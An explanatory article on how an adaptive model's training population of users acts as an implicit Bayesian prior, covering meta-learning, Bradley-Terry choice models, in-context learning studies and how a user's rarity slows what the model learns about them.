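# How the pretraining distribution of users limits what an adaptive model can learn about new ones

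## Training users, new users and what adapting means

An adaptive model is a machine-learning model that changes its predictions or behavior for a user based on evidence about that user. For example, a chat assistant might shorten its answers for someone who keeps choosing short ones. Evidence about any one person is usually limited, perhaps to a handful of choices or remarks, so the model depends heavily on what it learned from other users. Its training population consists of the real or synthetic users whose data it was trained on, in the proportions in which each kind of user appears. A new user may resemble most of these users, a few of them, or none.

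Suppose an assistant has a record of three choices by a new user, Ana. She asked how to descale a kettle and chose a four-line answer over a full page. She then chose the shorter of two explanations of inflation and the shorter of two draft emails to her landlord. Now she asks about a pain in her knee, and the assistant has to predict which of two answers she will choose. One is four lines long, and the other fills a page with possible causes, warning signs and advice on when to see a doctor.

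Ana's choices fit more than one sort of person, though the short answer is the natural guess. She may like brevity everywhere, or she may like it for chores and want every detail about her health. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) point out in *FSPO*, a method for personalizing language models, that N two-way choices amount to an N-bit description of a user. Three choices have 2³ = 8 possible outcomes, so they can sort people into at most eight groups, and people differ in far more than eight ways. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why people disagree when they compare AI answers, lists causes that include an answer's technical depth, its style, and whether a refusal was appropriate. An assistant's prediction about the knee therefore has to come partly from its experience with other users.

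### Each user as a learning task

Researchers often treat each user as a separate learning task. Singh and colleagues take one user from the training data, show the model a few of that user's comparisons, and have it predict the user's choice in a comparison that was held back. Training then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error on held-back choices, averaged over users. Each task is like Ana's, except that the user's fourth choice is already known.

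Training a model to adapt to new users is a form of meta-learning, which means training on many tasks so that the model can learn a new one from few examples. An outer loop runs over the training users and changes the weights they share, and an inner loop adapts the model to one user. The inner loop can happen entirely within the model's input, without changing the weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the language model GPT-3, calls this in-context learning. The paper deliberately leaves open whether a model in this mode learns a task from scratch or recognizes a pattern from its training. The difference matters a lot for an unusual user, because a model can only recognize patterns that its training data contained.

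The vocabulary for the inner loop comes from Bayesian statistics. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) explain it in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* with the example of a biologist who has found a new insect species, has measured three specimens at 16, 12 and 15 cm, and wants to predict the length of the next. The specimens average 14.3 cm. But the biologist also knows that the mean lengths of insect species cluster around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and that individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Bayes' theorem combines this knowledge with the measurements to give a best prediction of about 13.8 cm, which is below the specimens' average because most species are smaller.

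The general knowledge about species is the prior. Translated to users, the prior consists of the probabilities that a model in effect gives to different kinds of user before it has any evidence about this one. The likelihood is the probability that a given kind of user would have made the choices on record. The posterior consists of the probabilities after the evidence has come in, and it is proportional to the product of the other two:

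posterior(kind of user) ∝ prior(kind of user) × likelihood(choices, given that kind of user)

Nobody needs to write the prior down, because training on many users yields one implicitly.

Suppose Ana's assistant allows for just two kinds of user. Seventy percent of users want short answers to everything, and thirty percent want short answers except on health. None of Ana's three questions concerned health, so both kinds of user would have made her choices with the same probability. The posterior therefore stays at seventy to thirty, and the prediction about the knee depends entirely on the prior. An earlier choice about a headache would have helped distinguish the two kinds of user, which even ten choices about kettles could not do.

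The support of a prior is the set of users to whom it gives a probability above zero. In this miniature case it has two members. A user who wants long answers to everything is outside it, and since Bayes' theorem multiplies by the prior, a probability that starts at zero remains there whatever that user goes on to choose. (Papers on meta-learning also speak of a "support set", by which they mean something unrelated, namely the few examples available from a new task. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026), for instance, uses the phrase for a user's profile.)

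### From scores to choices

To compute a likelihood, one needs a rule that connects what a user likes to what the user chooses. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a reward, a single number for how much the user likes it, and that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two rewards:

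P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If a user's reward is 3 for the short answer about the knee and 1 for the long one, the difference is 2 and the user chooses the short answer with a probability of about 88 percent. A difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 0 gives an even chance. Rewards of 103 and 101 also differ by 2, so they again give 88 percent. Comparisons can therefore reveal only differences between rewards and never their absolute level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

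Assume that users who always want brevity favor the short answer about the knee by 2 points, and users who want detail on health favor the long one by 2 points. Under the formula, the first group chooses the short answer 88 percent of the time and the second group 12 percent. Weighting these rates by the posterior gives a probability of 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12, or about 65 percent, that Ana chooses the short answer.

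Developers usually fit one reward function to everyone's comparisons. A personalized reward model instead scores answers by how much a particular user would like them, so the same answer can have a high reward for Ana and a low one for her neighbor. People may also differ in how closely their choices follow their own rewards. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension that multiplies the difference in reward between two answers by a factor β, specific to each person. With a difference of 2 and a β of 1, the person picks the better-liked answer 88 percent of the time. With a β of 0.25, the figure drops to 62 percent, even though the person's tastes are the same. Inattention or a lack of expertise on the topic could produce a low β.

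### Where the adaptation happens

Evidence about a user can enter a system at three points: the prompt, a small set of weights specific to that user, and the weights of the whole model.

Adaptation in the prompt means including the user's data in the model's input along with the new question. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as finding the most probable response given both the query and the user's personal data, which may include a profile, past conversations, reviews or ratings. A system can include all of the data, but more often it summarizes the data first or retrieves only the records relevant to the question. For Ana, the assistant would receive her three choices as text, followed by the two answers about the knee. Its weights, and the prior they encode, would be the same for her as for everyone else.

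With per-user weights, users share most of the model, and only a small part is specific to each user. That part may be an adapter, an add-on module trained on one person's data. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an even smaller part, a set of weights for combining shared base reward functions. The weighted sum of these functions is the user's own reward. Training chooses a good starting point for a new user's weights, and a few steps of gradient descent then fit them to that user's comparisons.

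A toy version with two base functions, one for brevity and one for warmth, shows the mechanism. Ana starts with a weight of 0.5 on each. In all three of her comparisons, the answer she chose scores one point higher on brevity and one point lower on warmth than the answer she rejected. The two differences cancel at first, so the model gives each choice a probability of 50 percent. One gradient step with a step size of 0.4 moves the weights to 1.1 for brevity and −0.1 for warmth, and the model now gives a fourth choice of the same type a probability of 77 percent. The starting point acts as a prior here, because so few examples cannot move the weights far from it. The base functions also limit what the model can learn about Ana. If neither of them measures whether an answer cites its sources, no weights can express a preference for citations.

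The remaining option is to train the whole model further. Brown and colleagues report that such fine-tuning typically uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples, and Ana has supplied three. Developers can pool feedback from many users, but this changes the model for all of them. It effectively alters the training population, and with it the prior the model applies to the next new user.

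### Four ways of being new

Cai and colleagues define unseen users as people who are absent from the training phase but provide a few preference examples afterwards. Nearly everyone who opens an assistant for the first time is unseen in this sense, and for most of them being unseen is harmless. A student who wants a plain explanation with one worked example is new, but the training data may contain thousands of people who want the same. A model needs only one or two preference examples to learn what this student wants, and would have done fairly well with none.

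A rare user is someone whose pattern of preferences has a small share in the training population. For example, a retired engineer might want every answer to open with the strongest objection to it, when only one training user in two thousand chose answers that way. The pattern is inside the support, so the model can in principle infer it from evidence, but its prior probability is very low. Rarity also depends on the model. The same engineer would be an ordinary user of an assistant trained on professional reviewers' comparisons.

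An unrepresented user has preferences outside the support of the training distribution, so no amount of evidence makes the model settle on them. Such preferences can be common in the world and still be missing from the training population. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, others a secular one. Developers commonly collect preferences by having a language model write candidate replies and asking people to pick one. If the model writes only secular replies, the data can't show the preference for a religious one, however many participants hold it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) makes the more general point that a dataset can have diverse participants but give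 them the chance to express only a narrow range of opinions.

The last way users can be new is in how they show what they like. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked ChatGPT for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop, received grand copy about timekeeping and innovation, and replied "SHORTER". A preference for brevity is common, but this form of feedback may be new to a model that has learned about users from choices between pairs of answers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) sorts feedback in ordinary conversation into praise, rephrased requests, remarks that the answer was wrong (with or without a correction), and requests for clarification. A user who dislikes an answer and changes the subject fits none of these categories.

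Numerical ratings raise the same difficulty. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026), which adapts an English questionnaire about technology for Chinese speakers, cites evidence that East Asian respondents use the middle of a rating scale more, and its ends less, than North American respondents do. If one person rates an answer 1 out of 7, another who dislikes it just as much may rate it 3. A model that has learned to interpret ratings from people like the first will interpret the 3 as near-indifference.

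In Bayesian terms, the model's prior is poor for rare and unrepresented users, whereas its likelihood is wrong for users who give unfamiliar feedback. A wider range of preferences in the training data would therefore do little for the person who gives a 3, who needs a model that can also learn how its users express themselves. The same user can have both problems, and it may be impossible to tell them apart from a few choices.

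### Demographic minorities and rare preferences

Rare users need not belong to demographic minorities, though the literature sometimes encourages equating the two. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), a paper on training language models on diverse preferences, attributes this diversity to differences in race, ethnicity, age and gender between groups of people. But the minority in one of its own illustrations is defined by a strong preference for concise responses, not by any demographic trait.

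A hypothetical training population has 1,000 users, 950 from an ethnic majority and 50 from a minority. In each group, 80 percent prefer short answers. A minority user who prefers short answers shares this preference with 799 other training users, and the model will serve that user as well as it serves anyone. Five of the majority users want every answer to open with an objection. They belong to the largest group in the data, but their preference is held by only 0.5 percent of training users. A developer who checked only that each ethnic group was represented in the right proportion would not learn how the model treats these five users.

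Social scientists call the error of reasoning from the group to the person the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) give the example that white annotators may on average be more likely to label African-American Vernacular English as toxic, but it does not follow that every white annotator does so. Wu and Bodhwani similarly distinguish a demographic description, which identifies who someone is, from observed choices, which are better evidence of what that person prefers.

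Group membership can still be informative, and Orlikowski and colleagues accept that it may serve as a base rate when little else is available. Some preferences really are concentrated in small groups. If 30 of the 50 minority users want religious consolation after a loss, and only 10 of the other 950 do, then 4 percent of the whole population has this preference, and most of them belong to the minority. Those 30 are rare users because of what they want, while the remaining 20 members of the minority are as typical in this respect as nearly everyone else.

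## Why training on many users produces a prior over users

Under certain conditions, a model that has learned to predict users' held-back choices behaves as if it had counted the training users and applied Bayes' theorem to the counts. A small invented population shows why.

### Counting users with the same record

Suppose 1,000 training users each make a series of choices between a shorter and a longer answer. Nine hundred of them pick the shorter answer 80 percent of the time, and the other 100 pick the longer one 80 percent of the time. The data do not label users by type. Given only a user's choices so far, the model has to estimate the probability that the next choice will be the longer answer.

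On the first choice, about 180 of the 900 users and 80 of the 100 pick the longer answer, which makes 260. On the second choice, 36 of those 180 and 64 of those 80 pick it again, so 100 of the 260 do, or 38.5 percent. A model that has seen one longer choice cannot tell the 260 users apart, and must give all of them the same probability p. The usual measure of error is log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the user actually chose. Averaged over the 260 users, it is

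L(p) = −0.385 log p − 0.615 log(1 − p)

The slope of this function is −0.385/p + 0.615/(1 − p), which equals zero only at p = 0.385. With logarithms to base 2, the loss there is 0.96 bits. A model that ignores the first choice and predicts the population's overall rate of 26 percent has a loss of 1.01 bits. A model that assumes the user belongs to the second type and predicts 80 percent has a loss of 1.55 bits.

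The best prediction is therefore the share of users with the same record who go on to pick the longer answer. Bayes' theorem gives the same number. Of the 260 users, 80 belong to the second type, so its posterior probability is 31 percent, and 0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.2 is about 38.5 percent. The same argument applies to every possible record, and the total loss is an average over records, so a model that makes the best prediction for each record has the lowest total loss.

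Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give the general version. Let θ stand for a kind of user, τ for a complete sequence of choices, and π(τ) for the probability that the model gives to that sequence. The expected log loss is

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ | θ) [−log π(τ)] = −Σ_τ P(τ) log π(τ), where P(τ) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(τ | θ)

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy between P and π, and it is smallest when π equals P. The model's prediction for the next choice is then

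P(next choice | choices so far) = Σ_θ P(θ | choices so far) × P(next choice | θ, choices so far)

Statisticians call this the posterior predictive distribution. It averages the predictions for each kind of user, weighted by the posterior probability of that kind. The prior, P(θ), is each kind's share of the users in the training data.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025) show in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* that the optimal prediction under squared error is the posterior mean. For a choice between two answers, coded as 0 and 1, the mean is the probability of the answer coded 1, so squared error and log loss lead to the same prediction. For ratings, the predictions can differ a lot. If half the users with a given record would rate an answer 1 and the other half 7, a model trained with log loss predicts a distribution with peaks at 1 and 7, while one trained with squared error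 predicts 4, a rating none of them would give.

The table follows a new user who keeps picking the longer answer.

| Longer answers picked in a row | Probability that the user belongs to the second type | Probability that the next choice is the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 31% | 38% |
| 2 | 64% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% |

A user of the second type is four times as likely as one of the first to make a longer choice (0.8 against 0.2), so each longer choice multiplies the odds that the user is of the second type by four. Three longer choices in a row raise the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, then 16:9, then 64:9. Each shorter choice divides the odds by four, so after one of each, the probability that the user is of the second type is back at 10 percent.

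Three choices are very informative here because there are only two types and they differ sharply. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) gives a more realistic idea of how quickly a system learns about a user. It simulates a platform that picks which language model should answer each user and updates its beliefs about the user's tastes by Bayes' rule. The platform's prior is correct by design because the simulated users are drawn from it. Even so, after ten comparisons the platform has closed only 29 percent of the gap between serving the average taste and knowing the user's own.

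### From small agents to priors chosen in advance

Ortega and colleagues also claimed that the network's memory would come to track the summary of past evidence that Bayes' theorem requires. In the two-type example, this summary is the number of longer choices minus the number of shorter ones. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the claim on 14 small tasks with known Bayesian solutions. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, predicted the next observation in ten of the tasks and chose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs in the other four. After training, its predictions and earnings were almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian ones. The researchers also fitted a mapping between the network's memory states and the Bayesian summaries, and found that each system could approximately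 simulate the other.

Language models such as GPT-3 can learn from examples in a prompt, though they were not trained to do so. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) traces this ability to the structure of documents. A short biography typically moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model predicts the words better once it has inferred what kind of document it is processing. A prompt that lists a few famous people with their nationalities triggers the same inference, so the model supplies the nationality of the next person. In this account, the hidden variable is a "concept" behind the document, and the prior is the distribution of concepts in the pretraining text.

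Xie and colleagues proved that such predictions become optimal as the number of examples grows, but they assumed that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the concept behind the prompt is one of those in pretraining. For users, the second assumption excludes anyone not represented in the pretraining data. In their synthetic experiment, they also observed two effects that the theory does not cover. The trained models' accuracy depended on the order of the examples, and larger models learned better from prompts than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss.

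*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) turned the result into a method. A researcher chooses a prior, generates many artificial datasets from it, and trains a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) to make predictions on them. The trained model, called a prior-data fitted network, approximates the Bayesian prediction for a new dataset orders of magnitude faster than a standard sampling method. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* to produce whole posterior distributions similar in quality to those from conventional methods. A developer could deliberately set the prior over users by training on synthetic users instead of artificial datasets.

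Researchers can also recover the prior from a trained network. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, have a transformer generate long sequences from an empty prompt, then infer which task each sequence appears to come from. The distribution of these tasks is the network's implicit prior. For the two-type population, about 90 percent of the generated records should consist mostly of shorter choices, and about 10 percent mostly of longer ones. When Aswadi and colleagues trained a network on coin flips with every bias equally likely, the method recovered both the uniform prior and the correct posterior after a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros. Another network, trained on eight regression tasks, had a prior concentrated near those eight, although the researchers had drawn them from a much wider distribution.

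### What the result takes for granted

The counting argument gives the best possible predictions. Whether a real model makes them depends on its capacity, training and data.

A network needs enough capacity to represent every distinction the Bayesian solution makes. Mikulik and colleagues note that no one knows how to measure this effective capacity precisely. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), a ten-layer transformer approximated the Bayesian predictor in a range of regression problems, but less closely as the number of dimensions and task clusters grew. Human preferences probably have many more dimensions than these problems, so the approximation may well be worse for users.

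Training also has to reach the optimum, which would strictly require unlimited data. Wakayama and Suzuki split a model's error into the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect Bayesian and a "Bayes gap", the distance between the trained model and that ideal. For a simplified transformer they prove an upper bound on the gap. Applied to N training users with p choices each, and leaving out logarithms and a term for limited capacity, the bound is proportional to

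m/(pN) + 1/N

where m is the number of features the network learns. More choices per user reduce only the first term. Beyond some point, the bound improves only with more users.

Small experiments partly support this premise. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) found that transformers trained on up to about 64 regression tasks closely matched the Bayesian predictor for those tasks. Transformers trained on many more tasks did not reach the lowest possible training loss, but they did better on new tasks than the Bayesian predictor for their training tasks.

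The derivation also assumes that training users are independent draws from one population. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) allows observations within a sequence to depend on one another but still assumes that the tasks are independent. Synthetic experiments satisfy this assumption by construction, so they cannot show what happens when it fails, as it easily could with human data. If a developer hires 1,000 raters through two agencies, and each agency teaches its raters a house style, the data contain far fewer than 1,000 independent opinions.

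P(θ) weights each user by the number of training examples they contribute, so users don't necessarily have equal weight. A user whose 500 comparisons make up a hundred examples has a hundred times the weight of a user whose five comparisons make up a single example.

The new user must also be of a kind found in the training data, as Ortega and colleagues state. A Bayes-optimal model has no built-in way to detect when this is false. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes Bayes-optimal agents as acting in new situations "as if the uncertainty were known".

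The remaining premise is that the order of the evidence doesn't matter. In the two-type example, long-short-long and long-long-short lead to the same posterior. Order may matter with real users, who may change their minds, get tired, or learn from earlier answers. The general derivation still holds, because it allows each choice to depend on the previous ones. A "kind of user" is then a pattern over time, such as wanting long answers at first and short ones later. Aswadi and colleagues tested such a case, using sequences in which each observation depends on the one before it. The prior they recovered again matched the training tasks, though less clearly than in their other experiments.

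### Do large language models update like this?

A researcher who trains a small transformer knows the prior from the training data. Nobody knows the prior of a large language model, so a test of whether the model is Bayesian has to work for any prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, describe such a test for data whose order is irrelevant. It checks the martingale property, which means that predictions should not change, on average, when a Bayesian adds its own simulated data to the evidence, since simulated data contain no new information.

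In the two-type model, simulating a choice leaves the prediction unchanged on average. Before any evidence, the model predicts a 26 percent chance that the user will choose the longer answer. If it simulates a first choice, the result is the longer answer 26 percent of the time, and the prediction for the second choice rises to 38.5 percent. The other 74 percent of the time, the prediction falls to 21.6 percent. The weighted average is 0.26 × 38.5 + 0.74 × 21.6, which is 26 percent.

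Falck and colleagues gave language models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 a set of observations, had them generate more, and checked whether their predictions drifted. When the models saw 50 coin flips and generated 25 more, most passed, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures became more frequent when they generated 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models tested on simple medical records written in words, deviated there too. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

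That conclusion rules out exact Bayesian inference, but a model can fail the test and still predict nearly as well as a Bayesian would. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) measured how much the deviations increased log loss. After 256 binary observations, log loss exceeded the Bayesian value by 0.020 bits per prediction for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and by 0.011 bits for the 14-billion version. For comparison, predicting a fair coin flip has an expected log loss of one bit. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian prediction than to one based on raw frequencies, especially with few examples.

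An assistant seldom has 256 observations of a new user, though, and the gap can be much wider with fewer. When the 7-billion-parameter model continued a series of paired numbers, its loss relative to the Bayesian answer was 0.388 bits after 25 examples and 0.131 bits after 100.

Drift may also fade by itself. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its previous answers in the prompt. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. This stability is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it. The experiment also tested the model's consistency with its own answers, which differs from learning about another person.

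Two studies come closer to the case of a new user. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) described four types of moviegoer to seven open-weight models, showed them one person's ratings, and asked them to identify that person's type and predict the person's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably lead to accurate rating predictions. The Bayesian calculation used for comparison had somewhat more detailed information than the models, so part of the shortfall was to be expected. In a simpler test with coin flips, where the models and the Bayesian calculation had the same information, small models often changed their predictions too little and large ones often changed them too much.

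*Agentic-Priors* (2026) uses a language model to estimate a prior for a person's preferences, then applies Bayes' theorem outside the model. Across seven datasets of human choices, on subjects such as cars and beer, this method was never significantly worse than putting the same choices in the prompt. On four datasets, its lead over the prompted model grew as more choices were added, reaching as much as 17 percentage points. The model's general knowledge of people was good enough to build a useful prior, so the prompted model's main problem on those four datasets seems to have been updating on the choices.

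Large language models therefore seem to roughly approximate a Bayesian learner, and they do this better with simple data and many examples than with a person's first few choices. Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier, and both the size and direction of the errors varied with scale, so it is a poor guide to how closely the strongest current models approximate a Bayesian learner.

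### Two layers of prior in a deployed assistant

A deployed assistant has gone through at least two stages of training, on data from different people. In pretraining it learned to predict the next word of an enormous body of text. The objective is log loss, so the derivation carries over with authors in place of users. The model predicts best if it infers from the opening of a document what kind of person wrote it, starting from each kind's share of the training text. The result is a prior over writers weighted by how much they wrote, so a prolific forum poster contributes a great deal to it. People who have never published anything contribute nothing, even though they may also use the assistant.

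Post-training then adjusts the model using example answers and people's judgments of its own answers. This adds a second prior, which reflects a much smaller group of people. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) shows that further training can give a model expectations about users. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The paper compares these recommendations with those of an ideal Bayesian assistant. The pretrained model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, agreed with the ideal assistant about a third of the time, which is no better than chance. Agreement was 84 percent after fine-tuning on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations and 69 percent after fine-tuning on the users' true choices.

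According to the derivation, training on true choices should have been enough, given sufficient data and optimization. The lower figure suggests that fine-tuning can stop well short of the optimum. Tsvilodub and colleagues could also read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both fine-tuned models, more accurately in the one trained on Bayesian recommendations. When they transferred that model's estimates into the other model, the second model's recommendations improved, but not to the same level.

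Much of post-training rewards answers that people like instead of using log loss. The optimal answer is then the one with the highest expected reward under the posterior. Suppose an assistant serves the two-type population and earns a reward whenever it writes the length that the user would have picked. It starts with short answers. The user's first longer choice raises the probability that they want another to 38 percent, but the assistant still writes a short answer, so the user sees no sign that the posterior changed. The assistant switches to longer answers after the second longer choice, which raises the probability to 58 percent.

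The priors from pretraining and post-training can also cover different users. Pretraining text surely includes many condolence letters that appeal to the reader's faith, so the first prior gives some probability to users who want a religious reply. If all the candidate replies in post-training are secular, that preference is missing from the data behind the second prior. A grieving user who hopes for a religious reply then depends on whether a few words in the prompt can get the model to use what it learned in pretraining.

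## How rarity slows what a model learns about a user

In the two-type population, one user in ten preferred longer answers, and three longer choices in a row raised the probability that a user was of that type to 88 percent. Suppose instead that only one user in 1,000 prefers longer answers. These users still pick the longer answer 80 percent of the time, and everyone else picks it 20 percent of the time. Each longer choice still multiplies the odds by four, but the odds start at 1:999. Three longer choices raise them to 64:999, a probability of about 6 percent, and the model gives a fourth longer choice a probability of only 24 percent. It takes five longer choices in a row to reach roughly even odds (1,024:999), and ten if only one user in a million prefers longer answers.

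The model therefore needs only five more choices when the user's type is a thousand times rarer. Each choice multiplies the odds in favor of that type by four, so the number of choices needed is the logarithm of the starting odds against it, divided by the logarithm of four.

Real users are less consistent. A user who prefers longer answers will sometimes pick a short one, which divides the odds by four. These changes are easier to add up on a logarithmic scale measured in nats, where one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Choosing the longer answer adds 1.39 nats and choosing the shorter one subtracts 1.39, so a user who picks the longer answer 80 percent of the time supplies 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39, or 0.83 nats per choice on average. The starting deficit is 6.9 nats for a user who is one in 1,000 and 13.8 nats for one in a million, so making it up takes about 8 choices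 for the first and 17 for the second.

With so few choices, luck affects how soon a user reaches even odds. Only about half of the one-in-1,000 users have reached them after eight choices, and about 94 percent have after 15.

The table gives the number of choices needed for even odds. The last two columns are averages, and the final one assumes a weaker preference, in which the rare users pick the longer answer 60 percent of the time and everyone else picks it 40 percent of the time.

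| Share of users who prefer longer answers | All choices longer | 80% of choices longer | 60% of choices longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2 | 3 | 27 |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 6 | 57 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 8 | 85 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 17 | 170 |

Weak evidence slows learning much more than rarity does. A model reaches a 50% probability for a clear preference held by one user in a million sooner than for a faint preference held by one in ten.

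The same logarithm limits how much worse the model predicts because it does not know the user's type. The probability that a Bayesian model gives to a whole record of choices, P(τ), is a sum over all kinds of user, so it is at least as large as the term for the user's own kind:

P(τ) ≥ P(θ) × P(τ | θ)

Taking logarithms shows that the model's total log loss exceeds that of a model told the user's type in advance by at most log(1/P(θ)). For the one-in-1,000 user, this limit is 6.9 nats however many choices the user makes, so the average excess per choice must shrink as the record grows. Most of the excess falls on the early choices, though, and a user who leaves after four questions makes only early choices.

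Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted a formula of this kind to small transformers they had trained on synthetic text from five sources in equal proportions. The formula has separate terms for the prior on a task, the probability of each example under the right and wrong tasks, and the amount of evidence the model extracts per example. The priors they recovered from the models' learning curves were noisy but roughly equal. Longer examples led to faster learning. When fitted to the first 5 percent of each curve, the formula predicted the rest with a normalized error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best of three alternatives. The experiment supports the general shape of the curve, but it did not test a rare source because all five were equally common.

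### The general theorem

Users rarely fall into two types, and their choices may depend on one another. Azizian and Hasan prove a result that allows for both complications. Let θ* be the true task (here, the new user), T the number of examples in the prompt, and π the distribution of training tasks. On average, the error in identifying the task is at most

(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) × log(1/π(θ*)) / T + O(log T / T)

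The error on the left measures how much each candidate task's data would differ, per example, from the true task's data, averaged over the candidates according to their posterior probabilities. The Rényi divergence measures this difference, and it is zero when two tasks would produce data with identical probabilities. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, selects a version of the divergence. At ρ = 1/2, the factor in front is 3. The last term covers the remaining difficulty of telling tasks apart, and the prior has at most a negligible effect on it.

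When tasks vary continuously, π(θ*) is a density rather than a probability, and it measures how densely the training tasks cluster around θ*. Azizian and Hasan also give a version for separate types, where π(θ*) is that type's share of the training tasks.

Like the counting argument, the theorem describes an ideal Bayesian predictor. It requires π(θ*) to be above zero, since otherwise the error need not vanish. The other, technical conditions are that extreme observations are rare, the prior has a finite variance and a continuous density, similar tasks give similar probabilities to the same data, and no wrong task fits the data better than the true one by too wide a margin. The examples can depend on each other in any way that meets these conditions.

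The theorem is more useful for estimating the rate of learning than the number of examples needed. For the one-in-1,000 user, if we set ρ = 1/2 and omit the last term, the bound on the posterior probability of the wrong type is about 46/T. This bound exceeds 100 percent until the user has made about 46 choices, whereas the exact calculation gives even odds after about eight.

### Heavy tails and their price

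If users differ by degree, rarer users are those farther from the typical user, and the shape of the training distribution determines how sharply learning slows with that distance. A normal distribution has light tails, meaning its density falls extremely fast away from the center. Student's t-distribution has heavier tails, which get heavier as its degrees of freedom, ν, decrease.

For a user at a large distance d from the center, log(1/π) grows roughly as d²/2 under a standard normal distribution and as (ν + 1) log d under Student's t. With ν = 3, these terms are 50 and about 9 at a distance of 10, and 200 and about 12 at a distance of 20. A model trained on a heavy-tailed population should need far fewer examples from a very unusual user than one trained on a normal population.

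Heavier tails also call for a larger training population. Azizian and Hasan prove a second bound, on the gap between a model's average loss on its N training tasks and its average loss on new tasks from the same distribution. The bound shrinks as 1/√N. It grows with the number of examples per task, how strongly observations depend on earlier ones, and how heavy the tails are. Tail weight enters through q, the highest power of the distance from the center that the theorem assumes has a finite average. For the bound to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, it must include the factor δ^(−1/q).

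For δ = 0.001, this factor is about 32 for Student's t with ν = 3, where q is 2, and about 2 with ν = 10, where q is 9. Offsetting the difference would take roughly 200 times as many training tasks. That figure ignores other terms that depend on q, and it comes from a worst-case bound, so it is not a forecast. The same problem arises in ordinary sampling. If a population has many kinds of eccentric, most of the eccentrics in a sample of 1,000 people are the only one of their kind, and a model can easily memorize their answers without learning anything that applies to the next eccentric.

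Azizian and Hasan tested the trade-off by training small GPT-2-style transformers on numerical tasks. In the regression experiment, each task was a set of eight hidden coefficients, and the model saw up to 64 noisy input-output pairs. The training coefficients came from Student's t-distributions with ν equal to 3, 5 or 10, or from a normal distribution, all scaled to the same variance. Test tasks came from normal distributions centered at increasing distances from the training center. When every training step used a new task, models trained on lighter-tailed distributions did best on small shifts, and those trained on heavier-tailed ones did best on large shifts. When the researchers limited the number of training tasks, the heavy-tailed distributions lost their advantage on large shifts.

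A second experiment used an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, in which a quantity moves randomly but tends to drift back toward a mean. The model had to predict the next value from up to 32 earlier ones, without being given the mean or the speed of the drift. Heavy tails again helped with large shifts, and in this experiment they barely hurt performance on ordinary tasks. The size of the trade-off therefore varies between settings, and nobody knows how large it is for human preferences.

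The third experiment tested dependence over time with Volterra processes, in which every past value can influence the next. When the researchers cut the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500, the error on unshifted tasks tripled for the process with the longest memory and barely changed for the one with the shortest. By analogy, a developer would need more training users if people's choices depended heavily on their earlier ones.

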